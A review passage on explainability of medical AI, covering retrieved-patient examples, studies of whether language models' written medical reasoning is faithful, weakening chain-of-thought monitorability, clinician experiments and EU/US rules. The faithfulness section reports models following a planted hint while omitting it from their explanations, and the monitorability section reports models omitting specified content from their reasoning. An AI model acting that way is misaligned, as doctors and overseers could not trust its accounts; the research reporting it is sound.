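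*Retrieval* works with any trained network. A program records the network's internal activity for every past patient and displays the patients whose activity is closest to the new patient's. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) describes a related method that shows examples with the same predicted label alongside examples with a different one. Unlike prototypes, retrieved patients play no part in calculating the prediction.

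The distance between two patients in the model's internal space limits how much their predictions can differ. If the remaining layers can change the output by at most L for each unit of distance, the predictions for two patients at distance d differ by at most L × d, and are identical when d is 0.

A match on hidden-unit values does not guarantee that the patients are clinically alike. Suppose the earlier hidden unit, max(0, age score + lactate score − 3), is the only unit in its layer. It equals 2 for a patient with an age score of 4 and a lactate score of 1, and for one with an age score of 1 and a lactate score of 4. The program would present a young patient with very high lactate as a perfect match for an old patient with low lactate. Their predicted risks are the same, but a doctor would look for different problems and probably treat them differently.

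The choice of nearest patient can be arbitrary, because two networks that make the same prediction for every patient can retrieve different ones. Suppose a layer has two units of the form max(0, z), and a new patient's values are (0, 0). Patient A has (1, 0) and patient B has (0, 2), so A is closer. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it moves A to (10, 0), which makes B closer.

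Doctors may want to choose a treatment by checking whether similar patients who took a drug did better than those who didn't. This comparison estimates the drug's effect only if there is no unmeasured confounding, and it can hide moderation. In the earlier drug example, the biomarker made no difference to the risk of death without the drug. Representing it would not improve the predictions of a network trained on untreated patients, so the network would treat all old patients as alike. The comparison would then show an average benefit of 5 percentage points for old patients, when the benefit is 10 points for those with the biomarker and zero for the others.

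Examples don't show mediation either. If high blood pressure is common among the retrieved patients who had strokes, it might have caused the strokes, or the network might have grouped those patients together because of it.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can read a patient's record, predict an outcome or diagnosis, and write reasons for its prediction. The model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the record and on everything written so far. The written reasons can therefore influence the answer only if they come before it, as in *chain of thought* reasoning. Even then, the answer may also depend directly on the record.

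The written reasoning matters if it is a mediator inside the model, meaning that the patient's record affects the answer at least partly through it. Researchers call written reasons *faithful* if they reflect how the model reached its answer. A medically correct argument can still be unfaithful, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the reasoning or the record and checking whether the answer changes.

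In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. In one test, they cut off the reasoning early, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, then let the model continue from the altered text with the question still visible. Accuracy hardly changed. The models were also no more accurate when asked to reason in writing than when asked for the answer alone. Both results suggest that the models mostly answered from the question itself.

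In another test, Xu and colleagues changed details in the question. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", one model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. They also changed patients' age and sex, and altered negations. In 72.9% of cases, the new detail didn't appear in the reasoning and the answer stayed the same.

That percentage probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the changes they reviewed, and a careful doctor might also leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. The percentage comes only from the 11 open models, whose reasoning the researchers could read. These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 24% to 68% of the questions correctly, so they were much weaker than current leading models.

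*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 86% to 92% of 100 exam questions correctly. The researchers then blacked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that corresponded to steps in the model's reasoning. Blacking out a part changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

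Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons often didn't drive the answers. But a patient with a fever, a cough and a cloudy chest X-ray probably has pneumonia even if one of the three is missing, so each finding can matter without being necessary. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. Redundancy might explain this result too, if the evidence for a correct answer tends to be stronger and harder to undermine by changing one finding.

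Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But there were far fewer wrong answers than right ones for ChatGPT-5, 8 compared with 92, and its overall accuracy fell by 2 percentage points.

Their test with hints is more convincing. They added a sentence to each question stating that one wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half. A doctor who read an explanation that left out the hint would see medical arguments for a wrong diagnosis but not what had produced it. In a clinic, the hint could be a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in the patient's notes.

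Researchers disagree about how much to infer from such omissions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes one position in its title and cites a paper that defends the other, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation could omit one influence and correctly report the rest, but the omission would still be serious if the hint decided the answer.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in evaluating clinical reasoning and notes that nobody has extended the deletion test to free-text answers or to patients followed over time.

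### Answers without visible reasoning

A model has to write out its reasoning only for problems it can't solve otherwise, and such problems are becoming less common. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. For example, leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar figure, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

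These were not medical tasks, but many diagnoses take an experienced doctor less than 40 minutes. If a model can reach such a diagnosis without writing anything, the reasoning it does write may not have affected the diagnosis. Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful on problems too hard for the model to solve without it.

The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) link both trends to how developers build models. Better pretraining and some changes in network design improve reasoning without visible text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes.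 The researchers expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve.

Unlike scores, counterfactuals and examples, written reasons can name moderators and mediators outright. A model might write that a drug works better in patients with high inflammation, or that obesity damages the arteries by raising blood pressure. Such statements may well be correct, because the model learned from medical literature that includes trial results. But the model would probably write the same sentence about blood pressure whether or not it had used blood pressure to make its prediction, and the sentence adds no new evidence about the disease. A doctor can check the claim against the trials. To test whether the prediction depends on an interaction between treatment and inflammation, an analyst can edit the patient's record to show each of the four combinations of treatment (given or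 not) and inflammation (high or low), then compare the model's predictions.

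## Do explanations improve clinical decisions, and are they necessary?

An explanation could help a doctor even if it contains no reliable information about the disease, for example by revealing that the model has made a mistake. To test this, researchers need to compare clinicians who see a prediction and its explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction. A comparison with unaided clinicians would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

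*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is how far a clinician's decision moves toward the model's. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician follows the model when it is more accurate than they are and ignores it when it is less accurate. If a model is usually better than the clinicians, an explanation can improve their accuracy just by making them follow the model more often, without helping them spot the model's errors.

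### The test with a biased model

The best-known early experiment on this question is by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. A model estimated the likelihood of each possible cause (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). Half of the clinicians saw only these estimates, and the rest also saw heatmaps, which color the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

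In some cases, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, which should have warned clinicians that something was wrong.

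Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit of about 2 points with the biased model was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

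Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A highlighted collarbone shows which part of the image mattered, but a doctor still has to guess that the model was using bone density to estimate age.

### Accuracy in later experiments

Later experiments tested other kinds of explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with a prediction and a heatmap. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary-care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each physician saw a prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or reasons written by a language model.

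In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The table shows the improvement in accuracy over the group without AI, in percentage points.

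| Participants and explanation | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, heatmap | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 153 primary-care physicians, written reasons | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| 101 radiologists, five possible diagnoses | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 5.0 | 12.2 |

Heatmaps added 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons, which was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the heatmaps last, so practice could also explain the gain. The primary-care physicians did worse with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but this difference could also be due to chance.

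The study of radiologists provides the best evidence that explanations improve clinical decisions. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over its short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4's diagnoses were correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also received more accurate advice.

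Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant benefit when they included only cases in which the three versions of the advice were all right or all wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes cases in which the advice could have made a larger difference. That is a fair reason not to treat the second analysis as refuting the benefit, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

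*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles in medicine and other fields. People given a prediction and an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people given only a prediction by just 0.09. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add less than 1 point.

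The reported benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a high risk of bias (0.28) than in those with a low risk (0.05). Without the high-risk studies, the average benefit was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The average benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions (which include SHAP), 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant. Results varied considerably between studies, so some explanations may still help with particular tasks.

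The details of the explanation may matter more than its general type. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on image features than with ones based on prototypes. It also describes a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

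### Trust and appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues measured accuracy, trust and reliance in the same experiment. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Each evaluated 65 images without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of earlier images, as prototype networks do.

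| Measure | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Reliance (0 = ignores the model, 1 = adopts its estimate) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Only confidence changed significantly. Ten participants are too few to rule out moderate effects on the other measures, and individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Seeing the model's prediction had a much clearer effect, since the participants' average error without AI was 23.5 days. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by always copying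 it.

Many studies measure only whether clinicians like or accept an explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians about giving patients blood products before surgery. They accepted the model's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff preferred SHAP's bar charts to counterfactuals, which many found too complex for routine use. Neither result is evidence that explanations improve decisions, because clinicians can accept wrong advice or prefer a misleading chart.

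Explanations do not reliably increase clinicians' trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear, relevant explanations sometimes increased trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it.

Researchers have to look at correct and incorrect advice separately to find out whether explanations make doctors' reliance on it more appropriate. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed the diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list of five, 30.6% with the short answer and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify errors. That may be true compared with the list, but radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they had only the short answer.

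The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When shown step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct diagnoses in 90.8% of cases when the reasoning was correct and in 94.0% when it was not.

Xu and colleagues found a clearer example of over-reliance in a second experiment, in which 623 people without medical training tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Written reasons made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Correct predictions improved their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points without any explanation and by 13.4 with written reasons. Incorrect predictions lowered it by 14.6 points without any explanation and by 21.1 with written reasons.

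Incorrect predictions hardly affected the primary-care physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. Written reasons did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order another test.

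References to published sources may be easier to check than an account of the model's reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time.

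Physicians were more often correct when they judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer. This may be because checking sources helps, or because easier questions have clearer sources. The experiment could not separate these explanations because every answer came with citations.

Some studies report more favorable results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But the review also lists this experiment among three that showed signs of over-reliance or similar biases.

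### Other ways to help doctors use imperfect advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) changed the form of the advice without adding an explanation. The researchers asked 228 American critical-care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complex sepsis. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Each physician saw one type of advice, which the researchers withheld for one randomly chosen case.

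| Advice | Best choices made by physicians | Best choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice did significantly better or worse than none, but a single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the latter, which was less prescriptive, to protect physicians from the model's errors. Physicians who received one poor recommendation often chose a slightly different treatment that was better, and a few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians can therefore improve on bad advice without knowing the reasons behind it.

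Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Clinicians were less accurate when they saw inaccurate predictions, and withholding those predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance.

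A hospital can also collect the doctor's and the model's judgments independently and ask a second person to decide when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used existing data to compare this procedure with giving people AI advice and an explanation. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Among expert dermatologists, it improved accuracy by 3 percentage points, while explanations did not improve accuracy beyond advice alone. The procedure requires extra work because a second person has to review every disagreement.

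In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies. They report that the correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI had the most consistent effects. Researchers also commonly studied explanations, but these had less consistent effects.

### Is validated performance enough?

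The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. His examples, quoted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which they have used as a mood stabilizer for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to think other benefits to patients outweigh the loss of accuracy.

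Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on the weaknesses of current explanation methods. They advocate validating models thoroughly, on data from the hospitals that supplied the training records and from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. The experiments support part of their argument. Clinicians benefited much more from accurate predictions than from explanations, and heatmaps did not protect them from a biased model.

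The comparison with drugs is weaker for models that researchers have tested only on old records. Drug trials measure what happens to patients when doctors prescribe the drug. A test on old records measures only how well a model predicts outcomes under existing care, so the dangerous asthma rule for pneumonia patients would have passed it. Comparable evidence for a model would come from a trial in which some doctors use it and others don't.

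Most of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed included an explanation, but only 27 validated the model on outside data and only three evaluated it prospectively. The case for trusting a validated black box therefore doesn't yet apply to most of these models, and adding SHAP values doesn't replace the missing tests.

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a model's accuracy doesn't determine its effect on patients, because that effect also depends on how doctors respond. Sivaraman and colleagues' results support this, since physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. But these physicians received no explanation, so the result is a reason to test doctors and models together, not to prefer readable models.

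Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors may refuse to use a black box, in which case a less accurate but readable model could do more good. The greater acceptance of advice with clinical explanations partly supports this. But the clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' experiment moved most of the way toward the model's estimates without any explanation. London's objection is also weaker for tabular data, where readable models are often nearly as accurate.

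Other defenders of explanations say that they help people detect errors, contest decisions and judge whether a model suits a particular patient. How well explanations help detect errors depends on who uses them. A doctor looking at one heatmap has little time and no other cases for comparison, whereas the researchers who found the asthma pattern and the color sensitivity of melanoma classifiers studied whole models and thousands of images. The experiments provide little evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors at the bedside, but they did not test whether explanations help developers and auditors.

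None of these experiments measured whether explanations help patients or doctors contest a decision. An explanation could help by revealing that a model relied on incorrect data, such as an outdated smoking status. But Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining why a system reached a conclusion from justifying that conclusion. A patient challenging a refusal of treatment needs to know whether the refusal was medically right, which an accurate list of SHAP values doesn't show.

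A doctor judging whether a model suits a particular patient needs to know how well it works for similar patients. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis model on records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored significantly better than the original doctors' decisions. But in cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, this advantage disappeared, and the model's estimated score was slightly lower than the doctors'. Validation by subgroup revealed this difference, which a heatmap or importance score for one patient would not have shown.

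However, validation can't cover every unusual patient. If a patient has a rare condition that isn't among the model's features, a doctor should allow for it. To do that, the doctor needs a list of the features but not their importance scores.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks, and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

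The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For many of the listed uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

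These duties don't require anyone to identify the disease process or trace a network's internal computation. A doctor can interpret a predicted 20% risk of death if the instructions state which patients and what period it covers, and how accurate such estimates have been.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data used to develop it and the results of validation. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify, and developers of regulated devices have to meet the FDA's requirements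 for safety and effectiveness.

The American condition comes closer to requiring an explanation, but the "basis" of a recommendation is not a causal mechanism. A point score can meet the condition when doctors can see the points and the evidence for them, even if nobody knows why one of its features predicts death. The condition also depends on professionals recognizing a poor basis. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians could see that the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, but many still accepted the diagnosis.
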